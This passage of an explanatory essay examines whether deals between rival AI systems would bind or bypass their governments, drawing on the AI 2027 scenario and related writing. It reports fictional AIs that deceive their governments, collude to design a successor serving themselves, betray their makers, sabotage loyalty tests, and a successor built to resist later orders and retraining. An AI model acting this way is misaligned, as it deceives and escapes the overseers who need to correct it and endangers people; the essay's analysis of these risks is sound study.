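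The change would also take time. In the 2026 scenario, factories need almost a year to make enough of the new chips. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. They lift these restrictions gradually, after fitting large data centres with tamper-resistant devices that let auditors check that nobody is training AI. Two governments that could enforce such measures would already have solved much of the problem that the successor is meant to solve.

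In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that the two AIs would reach a deal, because one is much more powerful than the other and negotiation would be difficult. He also thinks advanced AIs may fear that their successors will not share their goals. An AI with that fear would have even more reason to distrust a successor that a rival had helped design.

### Would the humans be bound or bypassed?

A deal between two AI systems is not automatically a deal between the governments or companies they work for. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AIs both have goals that their makers did not intend. They design Consensus-1 to serve themselves while telling their governments that it will serve both countries, and it eventually kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the American AI is loyal and reports the negotiations to the White House, while the Chinese AI betrays its government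 in return for a share of the resources in space. The secret deal uses the same enforcement mechanism as the public treaty, so inspectors can confirm that both countries have installed the new chips and still not know that the secret deal exists.

These stories are fiction and provide no evidence of how likely such a betrayal is, but they do identify a real weakness. Two AIs that check each other's work protect themselves from each other but don't necessarily protect the humans. If no human could understand the successor, each government would have to rely on its own AI's report. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats offer China a set of tests to show that the Chinese AI is disloyal. China has older models run the tests, and the AI passes. The Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests, but neither side can prove its case.

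Human control also conflicts with commitment. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI that humans can shut down or change apparently could not merge with one they can't, because the other AI couldn't be sure that the humans would leave the merged system alone. Consensus-1 avoids this problem by putting the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it. That makes its promise credible, but it would also make a mistake in its design permanent.

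One compromise would be to let the successor's goals change only if both governments agree. Neither could then release itself from the deal, but together they could correct an error. This would work badly if the error favoured one of them, because that government could refuse to fix it. Alternatively, each government could have the power to shut the successor down on its own, which would be safer if the successor turned out to be dangerous. But each could then leave the deal whenever it liked, so the deal would again be an ordinary self-enforcing agreement.
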